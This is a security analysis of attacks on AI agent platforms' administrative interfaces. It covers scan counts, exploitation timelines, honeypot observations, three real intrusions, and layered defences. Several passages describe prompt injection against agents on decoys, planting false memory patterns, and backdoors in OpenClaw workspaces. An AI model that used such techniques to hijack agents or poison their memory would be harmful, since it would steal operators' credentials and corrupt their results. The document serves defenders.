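The technical evidence for Paperclip is strong. In the advisory in GitLab's *CVE-2026-41679* (2026), the reporter says they verified every step against the latest version and had an automated demonstration and a video. The chain needed six requests and no action by any victim. The wider damage is an inference from what such a server tends to hold. Layani says an attacker might reach source code, local credentials and internal services, among other things, depending on the deployment.

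Attackers appear to have used the flaw. On 23 April, CISA's assessment recorded only a proof of concept. Oasis Security published its technical details on 5 August, and on 17 August a European catalogue marked the flaw as exploited. The catalogue is kept by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and a network of European incident response teams. Its entry, which GCVE reproduces, is based on a response team's report of successful exploitation and has a confidence of 75%. It names no victim or attacker and lists the type of exploitation as unknown. The advisory had been public since April, so the attack may have come before or after Oasis Security published the details.

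For Ruflo, the official record supports the main technical claims that an outsider could get a command line in the bridge's container, read provider keys and plant false patterns. The effect of those patterns on agents' work is less certain. Mote writes that the system "can continue producing attacker-influenced results", which follows from how such memory works, but does not measure how often a planted pattern would be retrieved or change an answer. The rate would presumably vary with the pattern's wording, the tasks that followed and the model.

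CISA's assessment of 9 July recorded no exploitation of Ruflo, and *CVE-2026-59726*, a page from the patching software company Action1, lists no verified attacks. This is only modest reassurance for an operator whose bridge was open to the internet. Use of a stolen provider key eventually shows up on a bill, but a false record in the learning store might never produce anything the operator recognises as an attack.

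## How many interfaces are exposed and how quickly they are attacked

Suppose the kitchen-equipment wholesaler's forgotten administrative page is still open to the internet. A scan would count it as reachable even if it had a good login. To confirm that authentication is missing, the scanner has to request something that should require a password and receive it. A researcher who installs the same software in a laboratory and breaks in shows that an attack is possible, but not that anyone has tried it on the wholesaler. Evidence of real attacks has to come from observing attackers, either on the wholesaler's server or on a honeypot, a decoy system that records what attackers do.

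News reports often mix these four kinds of evidence, which support different conclusions. The count can be large for one kind and very small for another.

### What the scans counted

In a 2025 study, Xinyi Hou and colleagues found 320,102 LLM services on the public internet, running on 15 frameworks. Hammouchi and Lenzini, who cite the study in their paper on decoys, report that these services commonly lacked authentication and encryption. The figure counts reachable services, and they don't say how many of these lacked a login. Some may only run a model, with no tools or stored credentials, so the number of agent platforms may be lower.

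Hammouchi and Lenzini also write that attackers exploited Ray "at this scale". Oligo Security's 2024 evidence showed hundreds of compromised clusters, which is serious but about a thousandth of that scale.

Counts of reachable OpenClaw gateways should be interpreted with similar caution, because a gateway that responds to a scanner may still require a token or password, and its owner may already have installed the fixes.

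Wiz's February 2026 scan of LiteLLM gateways is more informative because it tested authentication. Wiz found 3,074 gateways through a search engine for internet-connected devices, and 294 of them (9.6%) accepted the example administrator key from LiteLLM's setup guide. According to The Hacker News, 191 of the 294 had no key set and would have accepted anything. The other 103 had authentication turned on but still used the example key.

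The remaining 2,780 gateways rejected that key, but some could still have had other weaknesses. Shriki reports that Wiz also confirmed hundreds of public gateways with CVE-2026-59822, a flaw that let callers reach LiteLLM's tool connections with a meaningless token. Wiz stole cloud credentials through a gateway in a laboratory demonstration, but nobody has reported the same attack on a gateway in real use.

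### Why the August count was no use

When Wiz repeated the scan in August, it found more than 85,000 LiteLLM gateways, about 28 times as many as in February. Wiz believes most of them were honeypots or test systems and says the two counts can't be compared.

A good honeypot answers a scanner the way the real program would. It may also accept the example key on purpose, as some of Wiz's did, so that its owner can see what an intruder does next. Honeypots therefore distort both the count of gateways and the share found open.

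Suppose 80,000 of the 85,000 were decoys and one in ten of the 5,000 real gateways accepted the example key. A scan would find 95% of the 85,000 open if every decoy also accepted the key and 0.6% open if none did, even though 10% of the real gateways would be open in both cases.

Researchers set up decoys for software that interests attackers, so counts of exposed servers become less reliable just when people most want accurate ones. The figure of 230,000 reachable Ray servers also included some decoys. February's 9.6% is the best available estimate for LiteLLM, but it is ten months old and many operators will have updated since.

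### PraisonAI and the four-hour attack

Sysdig, a security company, runs decoys on several cloud services to measure how soon attackers try to exploit a newly published flaw. The shortest time it has recorded for an agent platform was for PraisonAI, an open-source framework for running several agents together.

PraisonAI's older API server had authentication turned off in its code (Clark, 2026, *CVE-2026-44338*). Anyone who could reach the server could list the operator's agents and start their workflow. The server ignored the text of the caller's message, so a stranger could start the agents but couldn't tell them what to do. If the wholesaler had used PraisonAI to email a stock report to its suppliers every morning, a stranger could have sent the report a thousand times and run up the wholesaler's model bill. A stranger could do more harm by starting a workflow with more powerful tools.

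The sample deployment settings also opened the server to the network, with no warning that it lacked a login. Version 4.6.34 fixed the flaw, and PraisonAI's newer server listens only on loopback by default.

GitHub published the advisory on 11 May 2026. A scanner requested the list of agents 3 hours and 44 minutes later, and the reply showed that no login was needed. The scanner never started the workflow. Clark thinks it was compiling a list of vulnerable servers for other tools to use later. In terms of the five stages, the scanner reached the interface, found that it needed no identity and read a little of the configuration, but produced no effect.

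The attacker may have had more than four hours. GCVE's *CVE-2026-44338* (2026) includes a CISA assessment that notes a proof of concept and is dated 8 May, three days before Clark's starting point, so the flaw was probably public by 8 May.

### When the clock starts

The starting point matters even more for CVE-2026-42208, a flaw in how LiteLLM checked keys. Like Lilli's flaw, it allowed SQL injection. An attacker could exploit it without a valid key.

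LiteLLM's maintainers published an advisory on their project page on 20 April. GitHub added it to its global database, which many alerting tools read, on 24 April. The first attack that Sysdig saw came on 26 April, more than five days after the maintainers' advisory and, by the count in Clark's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026), 36 hours after GitHub's listing. OSV's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026) gives its publication date as 8 May, so anyone relying on it would have learned of the flaw 12 days after that attack.

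Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) reports that the first attack on Langflow's CVE-2026-33017 came about 20 hours after the advisory. The flaw let visitors to a public chatbot replace its workflow with their own code. Nobody had published a working exploit, but the advisory explained the flaw well enough for attackers to write one. Sysdig set up its Langflow decoys only after the advisory appeared, so it could have missed an earlier attack elsewhere.

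Attackers sometimes try to exploit a flaw before it is published. The security vendor GajShield, citing Bitsight, reports that a botnet (a network of hijacked machines) tried to exploit the Ray flaw CVE-2025-62593 on 24 November 2025. The CVE record and the fixed version both came out two days later. The botnet's attempt contained a mistake that should have made Ray reject it, so it probably failed.

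| Flaw | Starting point | First observed attack |
|---|---|---|
| PraisonAI, CVE-2026-44338 | CISA's assessment, 8 May 2026 | 3 days 3 hours later |
| PraisonAI, CVE-2026-44338 | GitHub's advisory, 11 May 2026 | 3 hours 44 minutes later |
| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-42208 | Advisory on the project's page, 20 April 2026 | 5 days 7 hours later |
| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-42208 | GitHub's global database, 24 April 2026 | 36 hours later |
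| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-42208 | OSV's record, 8 May 2026 | 12 days earlier |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-33017 | GitHub's advisory, 17 March 2026 | 20 hours later |
| Ray, CVE-2025-62593 | CVE record, 26 November 2025 | 2 days earlier |

Operators should probably measure their warning time from when their own alerts would have reported the flaw. A team whose scanner covers only flaws with CVE numbers had no warning in the LiteLLM case. Even a team that was alerted immediately would have had to patch unusually fast, since Sysdig puts the median time for organisations to install a patch at about 20 days.

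Flaws are sometimes disclosed before a complete fix is available. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports that attackers tried to exploit CVE-2026-40217, a flaw in LiteLLM's guardrails, within days of its disclosure on 10 April. According to Obsidian Security, the release with stronger restrictions on guardrail code came out on 22 April, so the first attempts may well have come before it.

### What attackers did on the decoys

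Hammouchi and Lenzini ran a decoy called InferD for eight weeks between May and July 2026. It imitated 14 services, including LiteLLM and OpenClaw, and recorded 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses. Of those addresses, 71% sent only one request, and almost two-thirds of all requests were only for a list of models or the front page. A high count of "attacks" on a decoy can therefore consist mostly of requests that check what is running there.

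Unlike the others, three addresses sent the imitation LiteLLM gateway 601 requests, each carrying a program for stealing credentials. The program would have searched the machine for about 80 named settings that usually hold keys, including those for model providers, cloud services and Stripe. It would then have used the machine's cloud identity to request more credentials. A second version, which appeared three days after the first, could also search Microsoft's cloud and Kubernetes, so somebody was still developing the program.

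The program was designed to hide the stolen keys in its reply to the gateway, inside what looked like the description of a tool. A security team watching only for unexpected outgoing connections would miss this. InferD never runs anything a visitor sends, so the program did not run. The attempt shows what the attackers wanted, but not how often their program would have worked.

Sysdig's Langflow decoys ran the attackers' code. The first visitors only confirmed that the flaw worked. About 25 hours after the advisory, a more thorough attacker copied the server's settings and searched for files containing passwords. Sysdig counted six IP addresses, but four sent identical code and the other two shared a server, so there may have been only two groups. The "Langflow AI pipelines" described as compromised in the title of Sysdig's post were its own decoys.

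The attacker who used CVE-2026-42208 against LiteLLM seemed to know the product. They went directly to the three database tables that hold virtual keys, provider keys and the gateway's settings, and ignored the tables of users and teams. Clark saw no later use of any stolen key, and concludes that the attacker either failed to get a working key or chose not to use it.

Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes several attacks that used CVE-2026-42271, a flaw in the function that LiteLLM users run to test a connection to a tool server. The function ran any program the caller named, and attackers used it to install a cryptocurrency miner. The installer then returned a normal reply, so the connection test appeared to succeed, and deleted its files while the miner kept running in memory. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure*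 (2026) lists the affected LiteLLM versions as 1.74.2 up to, but not including, 1.83.7.

Exploiting this flaw normally requires a valid key, but attackers can bypass that requirement by combining it with CVE-2026-48710, a flaw in Starlette, the web framework underneath LiteLLM. Wiz says other researchers have linked the Qilin ransomware group to this combination.

Wiz also reports attacks using CVE-2026-59822, the flaw it discovered. Its example is a request for the gateway's list of models, which is reconnaissance. Because the flaw concerns tools, this request is rather weak evidence that anyone used the access to run a tool.

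On other LiteLLM decoys, attackers read the master key from the running program's memory, which holds the key even if no file does. Some asked the model to identify itself, which would help them decide whether the stolen access was worth using. Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server* recorded about 3,900 requests from 73 addresses to LiteLLM's administrative functions. Many were guesses at common example keys. Others were attempts to read secret files through CVE-2026-35029, the flaw that let any user change the gateway's configuration.

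On decoys running agent software such as Flowise and LangChain, some attackers used prompt injection instead of an administrative interface. They tried to make the agent run a command that would contact their server. A message to the server told them that the agent had a command-running tool and had obeyed. Successful attacks again ended with a miner. Wiz didn't capture the prompts, so it inferred their likely wording from the commands that followed.

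### Three break-ins on working systems

A decoy has no customers, and the keys on it don't give access to anything, so it can't show what an intruder would do with a real company's data. Microsoft (2026) describes attacks on three working systems.

One compromised system was a LiteLLM gateway. Microsoft is highly confident that the attackers came in through the exposed gateway, and finds the evidence consistent with their having combined CVE-2026-42271 with the Starlette flaw. The attackers copied provider keys, the master key and the database password from the gateway's settings. After preparing the machine for mining and removing other criminals' miners, they used the database password to copy the stored model settings and virtual keys. They also added their own login key to one of the machine's service accounts. Installing the fixed version of LiteLLM would not have removed that key.

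The second system ran RAGFlow, which lets models answer questions from a company's documents. Somebody made the server contact an outside address, apparently as a test, and several days later attackers ran code on it. Microsoft couldn't establish which flaw they used. The attackers altered RAGFlow to send them a copy of every new provider key an administrator entered.

An operator who followed the usual advice and replaced the provider keys without first removing the altered code would have given the attacker the new keys too.

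The third was Kestra, a platform for automating work. Microsoft thinks the attackers used CVE-2026-49869 to bypass Kestra's login. They created a workflow that ran commands, read the settings of other containers on the same machine and installed a miner. A later workflow collected more data and saved it in Kestra's storage, where it would look like ordinary workflow output.

All three intrusions went through all five stages. Microsoft says in its summary that the attackers' objectives were consistent and included making money from the victims' computing power, but it found no miner on the RAGFlow system. Stealing credentials is the aim all three clearly share.

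Nobody in these accounts, on decoys or working systems, rewrote a system prompt, planted a false memory or loosened an approval rule. The intruders wanted keys and computing power, which they can sell or use without understanding the victim's business. Changing an assistant's advice would require a more specific motive. But the evidence is biased towards crimes that are easy to notice. Mining uses so much processing power that it is likely to be detected, and attackers have little reason to alter a decoy's instructions because no employee relies on them. The absence of tampering in these accounts suggests that it is less common than theft, but not how much less common.

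### What a KEV listing adds

CISA's KEV catalogue lists only flaws that attackers have used, so it is a better guide to real attacks than a severity score. It now contains many of the flaws in this history, including Langflow's CVE-2025-3248, which was added in May 2025. Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM to its Known Exploited*, reported the addition of CVE-2026-42208 on 11 May 2026. CVE-2026-42271 followed in June (Help Net Security, *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)*).

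CISA added more flaws to its KEV catalogue in August and September. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities to KEV* (2026) covers Langflow's CVE-2026-9198, which involved automatic login. CISA added the Ray flaw on 17 August. On 2 September it added seven flaws, including ones in LiteLLM, Kestra and Starlette, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026). By 9 September the catalogue also included CVE-2026-59822. According to the security vendor Brandefense, it also lists a flaw in GPUStack, which manages clusters of AI processors. GPUStack trusted requests that seemed to come over loopback, much as Paperclip did in its local mode.

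A listing in CISA's catalogue doesn't show how many victims there were or how far the attackers got, and it can come late. CISA listed CVE-2026-42208 about two weeks after Sysdig saw the first attack, and the Ray flaw almost nine months after the botnet's attempt. An operator who waited for CISA before acting would have been exposed throughout. The catalogue is more useful for deciding which old servers to check for signs of an intrusion.

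### How quickly AI finds the flaws

All these intervals start from a flaw that somebody had already found, and AI agents have also made finding flaws faster. CodeWall's agent started with Lilli's public documentation and reached its entire database in less than two hours. Another seller of automated testing reported that its agent found an attack path in OpenClaw in about 1 hour 40 minutes. Wiz's researchers found several of the flaws described above by using Anthropic's Claude Code to search LiteLLM's code for places where a user's input could run as code.

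Both timings come from companies that sell such tools and advertise their successes. Neither includes targets on which an agent found nothing, so they can't be used to estimate how long a typical platform would resist attack. They show that a platform can pass earlier testing, as Lilli had, and still have a flaw that an agent finds quickly.

It is harder to show that the attackers in this section used AI. Clark argues that AI now lets attackers turn a patch into a working attack within minutes, and thinks whoever attacked LiteLLM's database had either read its code or had help from a language model. Microsoft noticed that some of the code in its three cases was unusually tidy, with explanatory comments and careful error handling, but declined to say who or what wrote it.

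Sysdig also cites figures from the Zero Day Clock, a project that tracks how soon attackers exploit published flaws. The median time fell from 771 days in 2018 to hours in 2024. Most of that drop came before AI agents could reliably write exploits, so AI can't be the main cause. Attackers were already too fast for an operator who took 20 days to install a patch.

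## Defences, link by link

Attackers can exploit a flaw well before most organisations install the patch. Operators therefore need defences that work even when nobody has fixed or found the flaw. These defences can go at any of the five stages of a compromise path, so a strong check at one stage can make up for a missing check at another.

### Reaching the interface

A platform can refuse to start, and show an error, if the operator hasn't set an administrator password or token or has kept the example value from the setup guide. This check would have protected operators of exposed Ray clusters, Ruflo's bridge and PraisonAI's older server. It doesn't stop an operator from choosing a very common password, as the organisation with the public error page did, so it's better for the program to generate a long random one.

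Developers will want an exception for testing on their own machines. Allowing it only while the platform listens on loopback is not enough protection, because researchers have reached both OpenClaw and Paperclip on loopback through a browser.

Operators can also keep the administrative interface on a private network, at a different address from the chat page. The wholesaler's contractor would then have connected through a VPN (an encrypted connection into the office network) with an account that ended with the contract, so nobody would have had to remember to remove the access. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) cites the journalist Brian Krebs, who found hundreds of OpenClaw administrative interfaces on the public internet, leaking complete configuration files with their keys. A private network would have prevented this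 exposure. Moving only the administrative functions to one would not have protected Lilli, because the vulnerable function saved ordinary users' searches.

A browser inside the private network can still carry an outsider's request to the interface. The server can prevent this by checking the Origin header, where the browser names the website behind a request, and refusing any site that isn't on a short list. The transport rules in Model Context Protocol (2026) require MCP servers that use HTTP to make this check, and recommend that local servers listen only on loopback. The check would have made the token stolen from OpenClaw useless against a gateway on loopback.

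An origin check doesn't replace a login, because programs other than browsers can set the header to anything or omit it. The MCP rule requires servers to refuse a request only when the header is present and wrong. Developers may also leave such checks too loose to avoid breaking existing installations. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-11624* describes an MCP server that gained a host check in version 0.25.0 but by default accepts every host and prints a warning.

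### Obtaining an identity

A stolen credential is less useful if it soon expires. If the year-long login tokens in the activity log of Bain's Pyxis platform had lasted an hour, only those issued in the last hour would have worked. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived tokens, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend credentials that expire when the job is complete. Expiry does little against a fast attack. Levin's script took over OpenClaw in milliseconds, well within the life of even a one-minute token.

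Short-lived access tokens often come with a refresh token, which a program exchanges for a new access token. An attacker who steals the refresh token can keep renewing access, as CVE-2025-34291 allowed in Langflow. For programs that can't keep a secret, such as apps on a user's computer, the MCP rules therefore require the issuer to replace the refresh token at every exchange. If a thief and the owner both use the same refresh token, the second attempt fails and alerts the issuer.

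A credential should also work in only one place. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires a server to reject invalid tokens and tokens issued for another service, and forbids it from passing a caller's token on. If ChatGPT had rejected tokens issued for other services, the token from OpenAI's help forum would have been useless there. LiteLLM broke the rule against accepting invalid tokens when it let in callers who presented them (CVE-2026-59822). Restricting a token to one service works fully only if the issuer records which service the token is for, and not every issuer supports this.

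The same specification advises programs to request the fewest permissions they need and ask for more only when a server refuses a request. The wholesaler's assistant could hold a token that only permits order lookups, and obtain a second token, valid for five minutes, when a clerk asks for a refund.

A second factor would have prevented the impersonation at ServiceNow and stopped the Security Research Labs team from using the password shown on the error page. But it protects only the login, not the session that follows, so the tokens stolen from OpenClaw and Langflow would still have worked. A platform can reduce this weakness by asking for the second factor again before adding an administrator or a tool server.

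Hosted platforms also have to keep the right identity attached to each job. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) forbids servers from treating a session identifier as proof of who is calling. Servers must verify every request, and should store each queued job with a user identity taken from the token, never one that the caller supplied. The program that picks up the job needs to verify that identity again, as the LangSmith case showed.

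### Gaining authority

The LiteLLM and Paperclip flaws showed that each sensitive function should check authorisation itself. The function should check the caller's verified identity, the requested action and the affected fields against a policy, and continue only if the policy allows the request. The six agencies recommend that a central service make this decision afresh for every request. This keeps the rules consistent, but each function still has to call the service. A platform can enforce that by refusing to run any function whose developer has not declared a required permission.

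Developers can automatically test for missing permission checks by calling every endpoint as someone who isn't logged in, as an ordinary user and as a user from another company. An endpoint fails if it accepts a call that the policy forbids. Lilli's 22 open endpoints would probably have failed. The test also has to try each field separately, or it would miss flaws like LiteLLM's CVE-2026-47102, which concerned only the role field.

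These checks don't stop an intruder who has a real administrator's session. To limit that intruder, the platform needs to put approval rules and tool permissions under a separate identity, so that the one that runs the agent can't also loosen its limits. The agencies recommend barring agents from changing their own privileges, and OpenClaw's April repair did roughly this for the model. Applying the same rule to people would have helped against Levin's attack.

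Requiring a second person for every change would annoy the wholesaler's two IT staff, particularly when one is on holiday. The wholesaler could instead let either of them tighten a limit immediately but require both to loosen one. One person could then still stop all refunds in an emergency. The confirmation has to reach the second person through a separate login, unlike the one at ServiceNow.

Separate authority keeps the existing limits in place, but an intruder can still act within them, for example by issuing a €190 refund, which needs no supervisor. The security project OWASP recommends "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains as giving agents only the autonomy that a safe, bounded task requires. If the assistant rarely needs to issue refunds by itself, IT could set the limit for unsupervised refunds at zero.

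### Changing or reading state

When administrators edit a system prompt, the platform should save a new version and record who made it. IT can then see what changed and restore the old text. On Lilli, however, an intruder with write access to the database might have changed both the prompt and its history.

A digital signature makes such changes detectable. It is a code that only the holder of a private key can produce for a given text, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. At the wholesaler, signing would work like this:

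1. An administrator drafts a new prompt on the web page.
2. A colleague reviews the draft on a separate system, which holds the private key.
3. That system signs the text together with the assistant's name and a version number.
4. The runtime checks the signature before it uses the prompt. If the check fails, it keeps the last valid version and alerts IT.

The signature has to cover the version number, and the runtime has to store the latest version number, or an intruder could restore an old prompt with weaker rules. The same method can protect tool lists and approval rules. The agencies recommend cryptographic integrity checks for an agent's task definitions and constraints. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) includes prompt integrity in a proposed framework for web applications that use LLMs.

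If Lilli's prompts had been signed, the database flaw alone would not have let an intruder rewrite the assistant's instructions. Signing fails if the intruder can run code in the runtime, as in Langflow, because that code can remove the check. Signing also doesn't stop an intruder from reading data, but the wholesaler can limit that damage by deleting conversations it no longer needs and never displaying a stored key.

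Stored memory changes too often for a person to sign every record. The platform can instead attach provenance to each record, including the account or agent that wrote it, the task, the source, and the other records in the prompt at the time. The platform has to record these details itself, because an intruder would lie about them. If Ruflo's bridge had authenticated callers and recorded who wrote each pattern, an operator could have found everything a given account had planted.

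The list of earlier records lets IT trace indirect damage. If IT finds that $m$, the note about Thursday deliveries, is false, it can search for every record written while $m$ was in the prompt, then every record written while one of those was in the prompt, and so on. This search would find the planning agent's note about Friday staffing. It would also find many harmless notes, because a record can be in a prompt without influencing the answer. IT should therefore review the results before deleting any of them.

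OWASP's Agent Memory Guard, an open-source tool, combines provenance with snapshots and rollback, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard*. Its developer tested it on only 40 hand-picked attacks. Snapshots help only if the operator keeps them where the platform can't overwrite them, and restoring one also discards genuine notes written since. Y-Security's *AI Agent Security Cheat Sheet* adds simpler measures: separate memories for different users, size limits and expiry dates. A 30-day expiry would eventually have removed the false delivery note, but the staffing note would have lasted longer because the agent wrote it later.

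Some evidence suggests that protecting these stores matters a great deal. Zheng and colleagues summarise a test on a live OpenClaw installation in which attacks succeeded 24.6% of the time normally and 64% to 74% of the time after someone poisoned the agent's capabilities, identity or knowledge. They also cite Tan and colleagues, who planted multi-step backdoors in OpenClaw's workspace with 95.5% success, even against models that resisted single-message injection well. Tan and colleagues blame defences that don't track where the text in sensitive configuration files came from.

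### Producing an effect

Isolation limits what an intruder's code can reach. The platform runs each tool, and any user-written code, in its own restricted process or container with only the credentials it needs. This would have kept the provider keys from strangers who exploited Langflow's flaws. A container alone isn't enough, since Ruflo's bridge ran in one that also held the keys. This mistake is easy to repeat because, under MCP's authorisation rules, tool servers that run as local programs should take their credentials from their environment. An operator should therefore give each of these programs a separate environment.

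Isolation can also fail. A study cited by Zheng and colleagues tested OpenClaw's default defences against 47 attack scenarios. The defences succeeded in only 17% of them on average, and sandbox escapes were among the hardest attacks to stop.

The operator can also limit outbound connections by sending them through a proxy that permits only destinations on an allowlist. MCP's security guidance suggests such a proxy to keep tool connections away from internal services and from the addresses where cloud machines obtain credentials. An allowlist would have blocked many of the reverse shells on Ray clusters and stopped LiteLLM from sending its master key to an address that STAR Labs chose. It doesn't stop data from leaving by a permitted route. A program like the one sent to the InferD decoy could hide keys in a reply to an incoming request, and the wholesaler's stolen quotations would go through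 the company's own mail server. The email tool therefore needs its own rule, perhaps sending only to customers' registered addresses.

Logs can shorten an attack, though they don't block it. The platform should send each entry immediately to a separate system that the platform's own accounts can't edit. The agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs, that a human review any request to delete them, and that several independent monitors compare their records. Comparing records could reveal a compromised model gateway. If the provider's record shows an order lookup and the runtime's record shows a €190 refund, something between them changed the reply.

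The wholesaler can't have someone read every log entry, but it could start with alerts for rare events, such as a new administrator, a changed prompt, a looser approval rule or a new tool server. An intruder acting as a real administrator would still trigger these alerts. An alert is useful only if it goes somewhere other than the account that triggered it.

### The fewest links to cut

Few companies can afford all of these defences, but a graph can help them choose. Each node stands for what an intruder has gained so far, and each link for a step that the system currently allows. For example, the wholesaler could use the graph to choose defences that prevent an intruder from receiving copies of its quotations by email.

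| Link | From | To | Why the step works |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Internet | Administrative page | IT left the page open |
| b | Administrative page | Ordinary account | Anyone can register |
| c | Ordinary account | Administrator | The server doesn't check changes to the role field |
| d | Internet | Administrator | A hostile site can act through the IT manager's browser |
| e | Administrator | Altered system prompt | One person can change the prompt |
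| f | Administrator | Altered email tool | One person can change the tool |
| g | Altered system prompt | Copies sent | The email tool accepts any recipient |
| h | Altered email tool | Copies sent | The server can contact any address |

The intruder has four routes: a-b-c-e-g, a-b-c-f-h, d-e-g and d-f-h. Repairing the role flaw removes link c and closes the first two, but the browser attack still works. In general, let $V$ be the set of nodes and $E$ the set of links. The defender wants a minimum cut, which is the smallest set $C \subseteq E$ for which the graph $(V, E \setminus C)$ contains no route from the internet to the copies. By Menger's theorem, its size equals the largest number of routes that share no link.

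Here the routes a-b-c-e-g and d-f-h share no link, so one repair can't be enough, but any of seven pairs is. Removing g and h, by restricting recipients and outbound connections, also protects against ways in that nobody has discovered. Removing c and d is attractive because both are plain flaws that nobody needs, but the routes through e and f open again if a researcher finds another way to become an administrator.

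The history of LiteLLM supports placing defences near the end of the attack path. Stopping the administrative interface from registering local programs as tool servers would have broken STAR Labs' last three chains, though some operators rely on that feature. To account for such disruption, a defender can weight each link by how much blocking it would disrupt operators, then look for the set of links with the lowest total weight that blocks every path.

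A graph includes only the steps the analyst knows about, and each graph covers one outcome. Removing g and h wouldn't stop an administrator from reading quotations in stored conversations. Some steps also require two conditions at once, such as a stolen token and a missing origin check in OpenClaw, and the graph then needs a node for an intruder who can exploit both. Yang and colleagues list recovery and closing whole paths among the main challenges in defending multi-agent systems.

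### When one setting controls several checks

One control can remove more than one link. If a second person has to approve every change an administrator makes, the wholesaler removes links e and f together, but both return if that rule fails.

The effect can be large, as some invented numbers show. Suppose three independent checks each fail 10% of the time. All three fail together with probability $0.1^3 = 0.001$, or 0.1%. Now suppose they also depend on a shared setting that disables all three 10% of the time. If $p$ is the chance that each check fails by itself and $q$ the chance that the setting disables them all, the chance that nothing stops the attacker is

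$$q + (1-q)p^3 = 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.001 = 0.1009,$$

or about 10.1%, a hundred times higher.

Each check now fails more often, about 19% of the time, but that explains little of the increase in how often all three fail together. If the checks were independent, they would all fail only 0.7% of the time. Reducing each check's failures from causes other than the shared setting to 1% would still leave all three failing together about 10% of the time, while reducing the shared setting's failures to 1% would lower that to about 1.1%.

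Attackers look for the setting that removes the most obstacles, so a setting that controls several defences needs the strongest protection. OpenClaw's token was one such setting, because it controlled both the sandbox and the approval prompts. The agencies' central policy service creates a similar dependency, so its administrator logins should be separate from those for the agent platform.

Using several language models to check one another's work has the same problem. Yang and colleagues point out that agents that share a model, prompt or source of evidence can behave in correlated ways. For example, three reviewers that read the same poisoned memory may all approve the same mistake.

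### What Agent Audit can find in advance

Some of these weaknesses can be detected before deployment. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents an open-source program that examines an agent's code and configuration without running the agent. Its four scanners cover Python code, credentials left in files, MCP configuration and excessive system privileges. Together they apply 57 rules, including one for missing authentication in an MCP configuration.

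The Python scanner follows untrusted data through a function to see whether it reaches a dangerous operation, such as running a command. It starts with a confidence of 0.90 if the function is an agent's tool and 0.55 otherwise, then adjusts the score. Findings at 0.92 or above call for immediate action, and the program hides those below 0.30. If the scanner finds code that appears to make the input safe, it multiplies the score by 0.20, which would take a tool's finding from 0.90 to 0.18 and hide it. This saves developers from many false alarms, but one of the operations it accepts only checks the data's type, and confirming that an input is text doesn't make it safe to run.

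Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark of 22 samples with 42 known flaws and compared Agent Audit with two general-purpose scanners.

| Scanner | Flaws found | Flaws missed | False alarms | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Audit | 40 | 2 | 6 | 95.2% |
| Semgrep | 10 | 32 | 0 | 23.8% |
| Bandit | 11 | 26 | 0 | 29.7% |

Bandit's results add up to only 37 flaws. If it was tested on all 42, its share should be 26.2%, which doesn't change the comparison much.

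Agent Audit is clearly better at this task, and it scanned about 22,000 lines of code in under a second, so developers can run it on every change. But its makers also wrote the benchmark, and ten of the 42 flaws were in MCP configurations, which the other scanners don't interpret. The result doesn't show that Agent Audit would find 95% of the flaws in a new platform.

The tool would probably have missed much of what went wrong in the incidents of 2026. It follows data only within a single function, but the attack chain against LiteLLM worked because one function relied on a check in another. It examines JavaScript and TypeScript only by matching text patterns. It also can't tell whether an operator's firewall is open, so the operator still needs to test the running platform from outside.

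### What official guidance asks for

No major guidance yet treats the administrative interface of an agent platform as a subject of its own. Three documents come closest.

| Guidance | Force | What bears on administrative interfaces |
|---|---|---|
| MCP authorisation specification, July 2026 | Authorisation is optional; detailed rules apply to those who implement it over HTTP | A token with every request, a check that it is for this server, and few permissions |
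| Six agencies' guidance, May 2026 | Recommendations | Authorisation for each request, fresh credentials before privileged calls, and monitoring of privilege changes |
| OWASP's agentic Top 10, December 2025 | A list of risks with suggested mitigations | Protection against identity and privilege abuse, and against memory poisoning |

The MCP specification doesn't cover the web page where an administrator adds a tool server. Ruflo's bridge was both an MCP server and an administrative interface, so its rules would apply to the bridge. The specification would require an origin check but not a login.

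The six agencies' guidance, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, applies to administrative interfaces mainly through its general advice on privileges, secure defaults and logging. The agencies also refer readers to NIST's guidance on zero trust, an approach in which a request is not trusted just because it comes from inside the network. Ray was originally designed to trust such requests. The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out an agent that can create administrator accounts.

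*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) connects its ten categories to incidents where possible. None is specifically about administrative interfaces. The nearest is identity and privilege abuse, for which Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* lists short-lived credentials, permissions limited to one task, separate identities for agents and authorisation on every action. These would have helped in most of the cases since 2025. A security team that used the ten categories as a checklist could still overlook an administrative page that was open to the internet.

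### Recovering in the right order

After an intrusion, operators have to deal with credentials, accounts, code, configuration and memory in the right order. As Microsoft's RAGFlow case showed, they should revoke the old keys immediately but not enter new ones until the platform is clean.

1. **Contain the platform.** Pause the agents and disconnect the server from the internet and from the systems its tools use. Copy the logs, disk and running memory before anyone rebuilds the machine.
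2. **Cancel the old credentials.** Do this at the services that issued them, and include provider keys, tool passwords, refresh tokens, open sessions and the platform's master key.
3. **Remove unknown accounts.** Look for administrators, virtual keys, paired devices and login keys that nobody recognises. Check connected systems too, such as the company's identity directory.
4. **Rebuild the code.** Install the fixed version on a clean machine from a trusted source. Don't copy over plugins, guardrails or workflow components until someone has reviewed them.
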